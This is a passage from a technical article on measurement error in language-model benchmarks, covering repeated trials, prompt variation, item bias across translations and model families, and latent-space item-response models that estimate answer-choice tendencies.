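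The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the first model's success rates, since 0.9 and 0.5 each lie 0.2 from their mean. In general, the chance that two trials of the same item both succeed is the average of p², which equals the square of the mean rate plus Var(p). With enough items to estimate these averages, two trials per item therefore identify the variance of p but not its whole distribution. A third trial adds the average of p³, which helps show whether the rates are skewed, and each further trial adds the average of the next power of p.

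The variance of p across items reflects both item difficulty and δ, and separating the two requires data from several language models. If every model solves item 1 at a rate of 0.9 and item 2 at 0.5, the items differ in difficulty and no δ is needed to explain the rates. If one model has rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.5 and 0.9, the models are equally able and the items equally difficult, so the differences in rates come entirely from model-by-item effects of about 1.1 logits in either direction.

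Repeated attempts can also show whether an individual result reflects random variation or an item effect, though two are rarely enough. Five fresh attempts at item 2 will all fail only 1.5% of the time if C's success rate is 57%, but 73% of the time if it is 6%. Less extreme effects are much harder to estimate. At a success rate of 70%, the share of successes in five attempts has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so estimates of single effects usually have to rely partly on a prior.

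All of this assumes that p stays the same across trials. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this using existing records of a small Llama model that had attempted 500 competition math problems 256 times each in each of five sessions. If the success rate on a problem drifted between sessions, two attempts from the same session would resemble each other more than two from different sessions. Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation due to such drift at 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). For a problem that the model solves half the time, this means the success rate typically shifts by about 1.3 percentage points between sessions, which is negligible for most purposes.

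The finding covers one small model with fixed weights and settings. A company can update a model without changing its name, and then p may change without notice. Repeated requests may also fail to produce fresh answers. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer in 99.8% of the repeated cells. Chance variation came out as zero until Anand noticed the stored copies from the response identifiers.

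### The standard error of a mean score

The same split gives the uncertainty of an ordinary accuracy score. Suppose a benchmark has n items, drawn independently from a large population of possible items, and a model makes K trials at each. The share of successes on one item varies for two reasons. Its underlying rate p depends on which item was drawn, and this contributes Var(p). Around that rate, the average of K Bernoulli draws has variance p(1 − p)/K, which averages E[p(1 − p)]/K over the population, where E stands for the average. Averaging over n independent items divides both parts by n:

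Var(mean score) = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

For the model with rates of 0.9 and 0.5, Var(p) is 0.04 and E[p(1 − p)] is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17. With 100 items and one trial each, the variance is 0.0004 + 0.0017 = 0.0021, so the standard error is √0.0021, or about 0.046.

| Trials per item | Standard error for new items of the same kind | Standard error for these 100 items |
|---|---|---|
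| 1 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 0 |

The last column leaves out the item-sampling term, Var(p)/n. The term belongs in the error if an evaluator claims that a model is good at competition mathematics, because the 100 problems are then a sample, but not if the claim is only about those 100 problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives two examples where the particular questions are what matters, a driving test with published questions and a set of important unsolved research problems. Wang argues that for most benchmarks people care about the underlying ability, so the term should be included. Comparing total scores across repeated runs of the whole benchmark does not reveal it, because every run uses the same items.

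Whether model-by-item effects count as error also depends on the claim. A model's advantage on some items is a real part of its performance on a fixed set of items, but for a claim about ability in general, the average δ over the chosen items is an error that only more items can reduce.

Five trials on the same item share one δ, so five trials on each of 100 items should not be treated as 500 independent answers. In the example, doing so gives a standard error of 0.020, which is too small for new items (0.027) and too large for the fixed set (0.018). In a Rasch fit, it would count each δ five times and make θ look more certain than it is. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found errors of about a factor of two in both directions on real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. After they corrected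 the intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

### How much repeats are worth

With a single trial per item, the two terms of the variance add up to μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the mean success rate. In the example, before dividing by n, the sum is 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21 = 0.7 × 0.3. This total doesn't depend on how much the items differ, so accuracy from one trial gives a correct standard error for new items but not the split between the two terms. The split determines how much repeated trials can reduce the standard error. Unlimited repeats remove the chance term, and in the example this cuts the standard error from 0.046 to 0.020, or by 56%.

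The gains from repeated runs have been smaller on real benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained the most. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on 80% of the problems, so there was little random variation to average out. In logs of two Llama models with 10,000 attempts per problem on two mathematics benchmarks, Bay and Yearick found that Var(p) made up between 41% and 61% of μ(1 − μ). Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the interval by 22% to 36%. Unlimited attempts at one problem improved the precision of the average score about as much as single attempts at two different problems.

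If new items cost nothing, adding them improves precision more than repeating existing ones. In the example, 500 answers give a standard error of 0.020 when spread over 500 items and 0.027 when spread over 100. But someone has to write and check each new item. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, at the ratio of variances they measured, repeats become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a generated answer. They still consider precision a minor reason to repeat. Their main reason is that a single run cannot separate the two terms, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs to estimate them.

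Their percentages apply to a temperature of 0.3. Lower temperatures push p towards 0 or 1 on each item, so variation that was due to chance looks like differences between items. Wang observed this shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Chance contributed more of the noise than item sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and less at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

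Comparisons between two models also benefit more from repeats than single scores do. Suppose model A has success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 on the two halves of a benchmark, and model B has 0.8 and 0.4, so A leads by 0.1 on every item. If both take the same 100 items, the choice of items doesn't affect the expected gap, and five trials per item give the measured gap a standard error of 0.027. If each takes its own sample of 100 items, the standard error is 0.039. Unlimited trials would reduce it to zero in the first case and to 0.028 in the second.

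When two models take the same item, its difficulty cancels exactly on the logit scale, leaving θ_A − θ_B + δ_A − δ_B. The item-sampling error in a paired comparison therefore comes mostly from model-by-item effects. The rest arises because equal gaps in logits are not equal gaps in probability. Wang compared well over 100,000 pairs of models and found that chance usually contributed more error than item sampling. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from item sampling was typically less than half the standard error from chance. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, who looked at single scores and used a lower temperature. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimated that combining pairing with averaging shrinks the smallest detectable gap from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

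A common but imprecise way to measure the noise is to run the benchmark K times and take the spread of the K totals. Wang recommends measuring the spread between trials within each item and then averaging over items. For five runs of 100 items, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer, the variance of the first estimate is about 500 times that of the second, because five totals are too few to estimate a spread well. Wang also concludes that when random variation is large, analysts fitting item-response models can't reliably attribute odd results to particular questions.

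### When the effects follow a pattern

Most published response matrices have one answer per cell, and collecting more is often too expensive or no longer possible. Model-by-item effects can still be identified if they follow a pattern. Suppose a model has the same δ on all 40 items whose correct answer is "No". If the fit gives it a 70% chance on each, it should get about 28 right, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A model that gets only 16 right is more than four standard deviations below the prediction, which is hard to explain by chance. Because δ is the same on every item, we can detect it from 40 different items much as we would from 40 trials of one item.

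*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* applies two such patterns to a table of 1,348 models and 5,761 items. Independent effects would require a separate δ for each of the 7.8 million answers. The first pattern places every model and item on a two-dimensional map and makes success less likely as the distance between them grows, which takes about 14,000 coordinates. The second gives each model one effect for each of 41 categories of correct answer, or about 55,000 effects. A model's category effects must sum to zero, because an effect that was the same on every item would be indistinguishable from ability.

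This approach can separate δ, the model-specific item effect, from chance because it assumes that δ follows a pattern across item categories. Any part of δ that varies independently within a category still looks like chance, and poorly chosen categories can miss a large effect. Analysts can test the assumed pattern by using it to predict answers that they kept out of the fit. Better predictions support the pattern, but the variation it fails to predict is not necessarily random, and only repeated trials can show whether it is.

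### What repeats of one prompt leave out

Repeated trials with the same prompt separate random variation from constant effects, but they can't separate the effect of the prompt's wording from other constant effects. If one wording makes an item harder for a particular model, it does so in every trial, and the fit includes the added difficulty in δ. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' writing, makes the same point about agreement between runs, which generalises only to the one prompt and model used.

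A simplified version of Messing's formula shows where repeats help. With n items, V prompts and K trials of each combination, the variance of one model's mean score is

Var(items)/n + Var(prompts)/V + Var(item-by-prompt)/(nV) + Var(chance)/(nVK)

K appears only in the last term, so raising it does not shrink the second term, and neither does adding items. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of two percentage points, wording alone contributes a variance of 0.0004 to a test with a single wording, whether the test has 100 items or 10,000. Messing confirmed by simulation that an interval that ignores this term narrows as the benchmark grows and covers the true value less and less often. In a fixed-budget experiment on MMLU, asking every question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding questions first and then prompts.

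Near-deterministic decoding makes repeats even less informative. At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable next word. Suppose it must answer with a single letter and gives the correct letter a probability of 55% and a wrong one 45%. With ordinary sampling it would be right 55% of the time, but at temperature 0 it is right every time, and a slight rewording might make it wrong every time. Five identical answers show only that the procedure is repeatable. Results can still vary at temperature 0, and Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure moved accuracy by up to nine percentage points (one standard deviation).

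The alternative is to vary the prompt and treat the variants as repeats. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, did this for 15 open models on the 2,365 four-option questions in ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark. They tested 32 configurations, combining four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the options, and either zero or two worked examples. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer, so rerunning a configuration always gave the same result.

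For each model, Li and Ni then estimated the reliability of item difficulty, the share of the differences between items that would persist under other configurations. "Difficulty" here means how hard an item is for that one model, so in the notation above it combines b and δ. From one configuration, the reliability was at most 0.65 for every model and as low as 0.15 for one that scored well above chance. From the average of all 32, it was at least 0.85 for every model above chance. The two figures are linked by the Spearman–Brown formula, in which R₁ is the reliability from one configuration and V the number averaged:

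R_V = V × R₁ / (1 + (V − 1) × R₁)

By this formula, a model with R₁ = 0.65 needs five configurations to reach 0.90, and one with R₁ = 0.36 needs 16. Two very small models that scored near chance went from about 0.04 with one configuration to only about 0.55 with all 32, because a model that is mostly guessing has few stable differences between items. So when model-by-item effects are estimated from one prompt, a large part of what looks stable may come from the prompt.

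Averaging over configurations is not always right, though. Li and Ni average over wordings and option orders because nobody reports results by them, but they compare models separately for settings that are reported with published scores, such as the number of worked examples. Their reliability figures pool results with no examples and with two, but only to show how much averaging helps. The separation matters for rankings because Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and lost to it by 16.6 with two. An average over both settings would show only that Qwen did better.

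Most of Llama's drop in accuracy came from the layout of the examples. Its accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.68 when the two examples were in the same message as the question, and the drop ranged from 10 to 51 points depending on the wording of the instructions. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation, accuracy returned to 0.89. In an item-response model fitted only to the first layout, the drop would have appeared as lower ability or negative values of δ, and it would have recurred in every identical rerun.

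## Items that change difficulty across languages and test conditions

When Li and Ni put two worked examples in the same message as the question, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell by 21 percentage points. The average doesn't show whether this layout made every question somewhat harder or ruined some and left the rest alone. The same doubt arises when someone translates a benchmark and scores fall. An item-response model can represent both possibilities, with one term for the condition as a whole and another for each item in it:

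logit(p) = θ + γ(g) − b − d(i,g)

Here g is the condition, such as a language, γ(g) is its overall effect, and d(i,g) is the extra difficulty of item i in that condition. If English is the reference, γ and every d are zero in English. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an English item of difficulty 0. If γ is −1 in Swahili, the chance falls to 50%, and if the item also has d = 1, it falls to 27%.

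An item is biased in condition g if d(i,g) is not zero. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. The condition can also be a leaderboard's test protocol or an order of answer options. The index g can instead stand for a group of test-takers, such as one family of language models. In that case, d(i,g) is the part of the model-by-item effect δ that all members of the group share, with the sign reversed.

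An item with b = 3 in every language is hard but unbiased. If every item is one logit harder in Swahili, there is an overall gap (γ = −1) but no item bias. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on the method for people who write science tests, explains that two groups of students can differ significantly in total score even when no item is biased.

A biased item can still be fair, depending on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, treat a biased item as one whose content and purpose need inspection. Suppose language models have learned American law mostly from English text, so a question about it is unusually hard for them in Japanese. The question is unfair if the benchmark is meant to measure legal reasoning, but not if it is meant to measure knowledge of American law in Japanese.

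### Why a bias in every item looks like lower ability

Add any constant c to γ(g) and to every d(i,g):

θ + (γ(g) + c) − b − (d(i,g) + c) = θ + γ(g) − b − d(i,g)

The constant c cancels, so it doesn't change any predicted success rate and can't be estimated from any amount of data. For example, the predicted success rates are the same whether clumsy translation makes every item one logit harder (γ = 0 and every d = 1) or the models are one logit less able in that language (γ = −1 and every d = 0).

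Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for two groups of people and the two-parameter model in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*. In this model, each item's difficulty shifts by its discrimination times c. They note that with at least three items and very large groups, this shift is the only thing the data leave undetermined.

Giving the same models both versions of the test does not solve the problem. It would if we knew that each model was equally able in both languages, because γ would then be zero, but the evaluator is usually trying to find that out.

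*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fault in tests on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that human translators put into ten languages. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 98.4% in English and 45.2% in Bengali. Most of the gap arose because the model often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the scoring program failed to match with the expected numbers. Better answer extraction alone raised the Bengali score to 86.4%. Since the model could use Bengali numerals on any problem, an item-response fit would have attributed much of the loss to lower ability in Bengali.

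The data do determine relative shifts, because c cancels from the difference d(i,g) − d(j,g) between two items. For example, they can show that translation made item 1 one logit harder relative to item 2, but not whether item 1 became harder or item 2 became easier.

### One biased item or four

Suppose many models answer five items in English and in translation, and the log-odds of success fall by 2 logits on item 1 and by 1 logit on each of the other four. The fall on an item equals d − γ. To separate d from γ, an analyst must choose anchor items, which are assumed to have d = 0, or adopt some other rule.

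| Rule | γ | d for item 1 | d for items 2–5 | Biased items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 2–5 are anchors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 1 is the anchor | −2 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| The language has no overall effect | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| The biases average zero | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 5 |

All four rows predict the same success rates. The first looks most natural because it needs only one faulty item. But the second could be true if the models' ability drops by two logits in the new language and the translations of items 2 to 5 contain clues to the answers. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how grammatical gender can reveal which option fits when a question and its answer options are translated separately.

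To favor solutions with few faulty items, Chen and colleagues choose the equivalent solution with the smallest sum of absolute biases. In the example the sums are 1, 4, 6 and 1.6, so this rule selects the first row. Under the Rasch formula, the rule is the same as taking the median fall as the overall effect, and it gives the right answer whenever more than half of the items are unbiased.

The median rule can fail when bias is common. Suppose the language has no overall effect, but bad translation makes three of the five items one logit harder. The median fall in the log-odds of a correct answer is then 1, so the rule sets γ to −1. As a result, the three badly translated items look unbiased and the two well-translated items look one logit too easy.

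A popular alternative is to start with all the items as anchors, drop the ones that look biased, and repeat until the set stops changing. Each round judges the anchors on a scale that depends on those same anchors, so Wallin and Huang warn that the final set may still contain biased items. Using only a few anchors links the two scales imprecisely, but adding more increases the chance of including biased items.

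Choosing anchors from the same answers being tested also means that an ordinary significance test's false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed, because the test treats the anchors as fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues' method gives valid tests without named anchors, but only if their smallest-sum condition holds.

### The November 2026 study of translated benchmarks

In November 2026, three researchers at the University of Copenhagen published *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which tests two translated benchmarks for item bias. They gave MGSM to 102 language models in 11 languages, including English. They also gave 103 models 400 items from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, covering six subject areas in seven languages. All the models were open-weight, tuned to follow instructions, and smaller than 20 billion parameters. The models produced 568,900 answers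 in total.

The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately in each language and, for MMLU, in each subject area. Each fit has its own zero point, so the researchers needed anchor items to put the difficulties on one scale. They ranked the items by difficulty in every language and used the quarter whose ranks varied least as anchors. On MGSM this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test against English in each of the other ten languages.

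For each remaining item, they tested whether its difficulty still differed from the English version after the anchor correction. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. Among 90 flagged items in a language, about four or five should be false alarms if the individual tests are valid.

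| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tested items flagged | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Mean absolute shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

On MMLU, 69% of items are flagged in Swahili, which raises the average across languages. The other five languages range from 21% to 27% and average 24%. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu share the highest rate, but even the lowest is about a third. Pooled over both benchmarks, the shifts in difficulty are equivalent to about 22 percentage points for a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly, and to about 38 points on flagged items alone.

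The mean absolute shifts include some random error, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel when the shifts are averaged. If each of 102 models has an even chance of answering an item correctly, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 0.20 logits in one language and 0.28 for the difference between two. An unbiased item would then show an average absolute shift of about 0.22 logits. The error is larger for very easy or very hard items, which may help explain why MMLU has larger shifts than MGSM but fewer significant ones.

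The researchers also measured how stable the item parameters were across languages, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the items rank in the same order in every language and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. In the two-parameter fit to MGSM, W was 0.526 for difficulty and 0.185 for discrimination. On MMLU, it ranged across subject areas from 0.421 to 0.642 for difficulty and from 0.134 to 0.319 for discrimination. Difficulty rankings were therefore moderately consistent across languages, while discrimination rankings showed little consistency.

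Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, but random error explains little of its disagreement between languages. The researchers split the models into random halves and estimated discrimination in each half within one language. The halves correlated at 0.61 on average, compared with 0.10 between languages. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the correlation between halves implies a reliability of about 0.76 for the full set of models. Correcting for that would raise the correlation between languages only to about 0.14. Weights based on the discrimination of English items therefore can't be assumed to suit the Swahili version.

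Two measures of item stability give conflicting results by subject. Difficulty ranks agree better across languages in science and medicine (W = 0.647 under the Rasch formula) than in the other subjects (0.564), and the researchers recommend treating science items as more stable. Yet their test flagged 45% of items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the highest share of any subject area, and only 24% in the humanities. Rank agreement depends on how widely the difficulties are spread as well as on how far they shift. If one subject's items span eight logits and another's span two, a shift of 1.5 logits will reorder the second subject's items much more. Evaluators who want to reuse individual items should give more weight to the flags.

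### Anchors chosen from the same answers

The anchor rule is the weakest part of the study. The study uses the same answers to choose the most stable items as anchors and to test the remaining items, which brings back the problem with false-alarm rates. The rule also affects the headline percentages, because the tested items exclude the quarter that looked most stable. If all 63 MGSM anchors are unbiased, the average share of biased items on the whole benchmark is about 36% rather than 48%. Under the same assumption, the share for MMLU would be about 24%.

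A stable rank is also weak evidence that an item is unbiased. Suppose that 250 difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. If an item in the middle becomes one logit harder, it moves by about 62 places, but an item two standard deviations above the mean moves by only about 5. The rule may therefore favour very hard and very easy items, whose ranks can stay nearly the same despite large shifts in difficulty. The difficulties of these items are also the least precisely estimated.

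If most translations in a language share a fault, the most stable items may share it, and the correction will then treat the fault as part of the overall language effect. A misplaced zero point would also shift every tested item in that language by the same amount. If a large majority of flagged items shifted in the same direction, that would cast doubt on the anchors. The published averages use absolute shifts, so they don't show direction.

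Some flagged difficulty shifts may really be changes in discrimination. Take an item with b = −2 and a = 1, which a model at θ = 0 solves 88% of the time. If translation halves its discrimination and leaves b unchanged, the success rate falls to 73%. The Rasch formula has no discrimination parameter, so the drop appears as a rise of one logit in difficulty. This could be common, given how poorly discrimination agreed between languages.

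The test may also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The researchers chose high-ranking models from a public leaderboard, which can include many models derived from the same parent. If ten near-copies fail the same Swahili item, the fit counts ten independent failures, although they may have one cause.

Widespread bias is still plausible. Even for difficulty, W showed only about half of the agreement it could have shown, and that result does not depend on anchors. The exact shares are less certain. Choosing anchors with half of the models and testing items with the other half would remove one source of error. Repeating the analysis with the median rule would show how much the shares depend on the choice of anchors.

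### Mistranslation or missing skill

A flagged item may have a bad translation, or it may require something that the models are actually worse at in that language. Peter and colleagues found many bad translations in MGSM. In one German translation, a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts became a question about how many are. In another, a discount on every second glass became a discount on every additional glass.

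They also found scoring faults that would affect particular items. The scoring program treated a dot as a decimal point, so it could read the French number 2.000 as 2 instead of two thousand. GPT-5 initially scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Better extraction raised the French score to 90.0%, and corrected questions raised it to 98.4%, against 99.6% in English. After both fixes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had differences of at most 2 percentage points between any two languages.

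This is strong evidence that faulty data caused most of the apparent gap, but the method made that result more likely. Peter and colleagues retranslated a problem when most strong models failed it, then checked whether models could solve the new version. If not, they tried again or reworded the original. This procedure partly explains the strong models' near-perfect scores. It also missed errors that did not stop models from solving the problem, such as a "Tuesday" that became "Thursday" in German, which the researchers found only by reading the problems. Selecting problems by whether models solved them does not affect the improvement from better extraction.

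Weaker models still had a gap between languages after the corrections. Gemma 3 12B scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili. The Copenhagen study covers models of this size, so real differences in skill probably contributed to its results too. However, a uniform weakness in Swahili would only lower γ. A weakness biases individual items only if it affects some more than others, such as those with rare words.

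The most direct test is to correct a flagged item's translation and rerun the item on the same models. If the shift in difficulty disappears, the translation caused it. Peter and colleagues have released their corrected version of MGSM, so someone could repeat the Copenhagen analysis on it and count how many items are still flagged.

The models' answers also help identify the cause. If strong models agree on the number of girls who are in the scouts, they have correctly answered the question as worded in German. If only weak models fail and their errors vary, they more likely lack the skill. An item flagged in every language may have an unusual English version. Models may have memorised that version, for instance, since the English problems have been public for longer and appear on more websites. Changing the numbers in the English problem would test that explanation.

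Even a confirmed skill difference is not enough reason to remove an item. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models on the text of 42,180 school test items to predict item bias between groups of students. The text explained 4% to 32% of the variation in bias, depending on the groups compared. Many of the words associated with bias belonged to minor topics that the test was designed to cover. Removing items with those words would have made the groups' results more alike by narrowing what the test measured.

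### Bias between families of language models

Different items can also be hard for different groups of test-takers. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) argues that language models vary so much that the same question may work differently for different kinds.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for differences in item difficulty between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five benchmarks. They first fitted up to 128 abilities per model, without using family labels, and removed the variation that these abilities explained. They then estimated how much easier or harder each item remained for each family.

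They avoided the main weakness of the Copenhagen design by splitting the models by publisher. They used models from half of the publishers to select the items with the least family bias, and took the scores for the rankings from the other publishers' models. Then they repeated the process with the two halves reversed. The selected items made up half of the benchmark and were weighted to preserve its mix of subjects and difficulty.

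The overall rankings hardly changed, but models with close scores did switch places. The table shows how often this happened on the shorter test for pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full test. The last column gives the median for random selections of the same length and mix.

| Benchmark | Items with least family bias | Random items |
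|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Family bias explains only part of the difference between the columns. On the first four benchmarks, close pairs from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than with random items. Pairs from different families showed an extra effect of 7 to 18 points. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the results don't support a general correction in favour of any family. They suggest that a lead of less than one point often depends on which items are in the benchmark.

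The item biases partly replicated. Of the most biased fifth of items in one half of the models, 32% to 39% were also in the most biased fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. To look for a cause, Zheng and Yang matched 250 consistently biased items with less biased ones and had two language models label the content of each item, without showing them which group it was in. None of the ten yes-or-no features, such as whether an item involved space or time, reliably distinguished the two groups. The features were broad and no human experts checked the labels, so a narrower explanation remains possible.

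### Humans and language models

A test can compare people with language models only if its items work the same way for both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that if a personality test doesn't meet this requirement, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have personalities at all. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues apply the same idea to education in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, because teachers need to know which questions are unusually easy or hard for chatbots.

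On AI benchmarks, too many items may change relative difficulty between groups for the usual methods to work. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared item difficulties estimated from language models' answers with several human measures of difficulty. The correlations were weak but positive on ARC's science questions, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro. Some of the human measures are experts' ratings rather than success rates, which could weaken the correlations. But if the order of difficulty is that different for humans and language models, few items keep the same relative difficulty for both. There may then be no obvious anchors and no unbiased majority of items, which the median rule requires, so the estimated ability gap between humans and language models would depend mainly on which items the analyst chose to hold fixed.

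## Estimating a model's tendency to favour certain answers

In November 2026, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* fitted a latent-space item-response model to the answers of 1,348 language models on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning tasks. The fitted model places the language models and items on a map. Tests for item bias compare groups that an analyst names in advance, such as languages or families of models, but the map needs no named groups because the analyst looks afterwards for what neighbouring items have in common. Neighbouring items often had the same correct answer. The paper then estimated how much each language model's success depended on which answer was correct, and how its rank changed when that contribution was removed.

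### Models and items on one map

Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions*, introduced the latent-space model for people taking tests. It subtracts a distance from the Rasch formula:

logit(p) = θ − b − D

The model-by-item effect δ is now −D, where D is the distance between the language model and the item on the map. If θ = 2 and b = 0, the model has a 73% chance of solving an item at distance 1 and a 27% chance at distance 3.

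Suppose 100 people take a test of six equally hard items. Half solve only the three algebra items, and the other half solve only the three geometry items. Everyone has three right answers, so the Rasch formula gives everyone a 50% chance on every item. When Jeon and colleagues fitted a map to answers with this pattern, the two groups were far apart on it, each close to the items it had solved.

Only the distances affect the predictions, so the map's axes have no meaning. Distances are never negative, so θ is now the log-odds of success on an item of difficulty 0 at the model's own position. A comparison of overall performance therefore has to use each model's θ minus its average distance from the items.

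### "Yes" items and "No" items

The answers came from a public leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, each model received three worked examples per task and chose from a fixed set of options. In the Navigation task, a model must determine whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. The task's 250 items formed two separate clusters on the map, one containing the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and the other the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". The fit used only whether each answer was right or wrong, and the researchers added the correct answers to the map afterwards.

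To measure this clustering, they counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task had the same correct answer as the item. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all the neighbours match. Items answered with "Yes" or "No" scored 0.96, and items answered with a letter scored 0.37.

Some models do far better on items with one answer than on items with another. In Web of Lies, a model must work out whether a person is telling the truth from a chain of statements about who lies. BgGPT solved all 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer is "No", while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. The task has only two options, so BgGPT must have answered "Yes" to all 250 items and Hebrew-Gemma "No". BgGPT's accuracy of 49% is therefore just the share of "Yes" items. Both kinds of item are solvable, since a third model, calme,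 solved 111 of the "Yes" items and 118 of the "No" items.

### An effect for each correct answer

To represent such patterns directly, the researchers added a term λ:

logit(p) = θ − b − D + λ(m,c)

Here λ(m,c) is the amount by which model m does better or worse on items whose correct answer is in category c. They compared three versions:

- The first has no λ.
- The second gives each model 41 effects, one for each correct answer in the benchmark: "Yes", "No", "True", "False", "Valid", "Invalid", 18 letters and 17 numbers.
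- The third gives each model 123 effects, one for each combination of task and answer, so a model can lean towards "Yes" in one task and "No" in another.

The precision of λ depends on how many items share it. If a category has 400 items and the model has an even chance on each, the standard error of λ is about 0.10 logits, taking the other terms as known. For a category with 25 items, it is 0.40.

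To keep the effects separate from ability, the researchers centred them so that each model's effects sum to zero, with every category counting equally however many items it has.

With λ in the formula, the map no longer has to account for most of the clustering by answer:

| Correct answers | Items | No answer effects | 41 effects | 123 effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
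| True/False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid/Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Letters | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Numbers | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The second version already fits "True" and "False" closely because they occur in only one task. "Yes" and "No" occur in four tasks, and an effect shared across those tasks leaves much of the clustering of these answers unexplained, so a model's tendency to favour "Yes" must differ between tasks.

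In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found a similar lack of consistency when they corrected the answers of 12 open models. Their method subtracts the average log-probability that a model gives to each answer on a small balanced sample of questions. A correction from one dataset kept at least 80% of its benefit on another in only 22% of cases. When the correction was applied to a different model or prompt format, it kept that much in 10% of cases.

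The map still improves prediction when answer effects are included. In a separate test with 100 models, the researchers hid about a tenth of the answers and predicted them with task-and-answer effects alone, then with a map as well. Adding the map reduced the average prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, and the error fell in all ten repetitions. The typical probability given to the actual result (the geometric mean) rose from 70.2% to 71.7%. Both predictions included answer effects, so the test doesn't show how much those effects improve prediction.

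### Two models fourteen answers apart

A variant of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model solved 3,253 items, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 3,239, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. The researchers gave each model two scores from the version with 41 effects. The full score is θ minus the average distance plus the average answer effect, with both averages taken over all the items. The adjusted score leaves out the answer effect.

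| | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ability θ | −0.62 | 3.89 |
| Average distance | 2.71 | 4.81 |
| Adjusted score | −3.32 | −0.92 |
| Average answer effect | 0.84 | −1.30 |
| Full score | −2.49 | −2.22 |
| Rank by full score | 396 | 344 |
| Rank by adjusted score | 814 | 97 |

Leaving out the answer effect moved Phi down 418 places and DeepSeek up 247. The median change was only 61 places with 41 effects and 22 places with 123. In the version with 123 effects, Phi's adjusted rank was 615 and DeepSeek's was 229. Of the top 50 models in the version without answer effects, 28 stayed in the top 50 by adjusted score with 41 effects, and 40 did with 123. The ranks were numerically stable, since refitting from slightly different starting points moved Phi by at most two places and DeepSeek not at all.

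### How the centring rule moves the ranks

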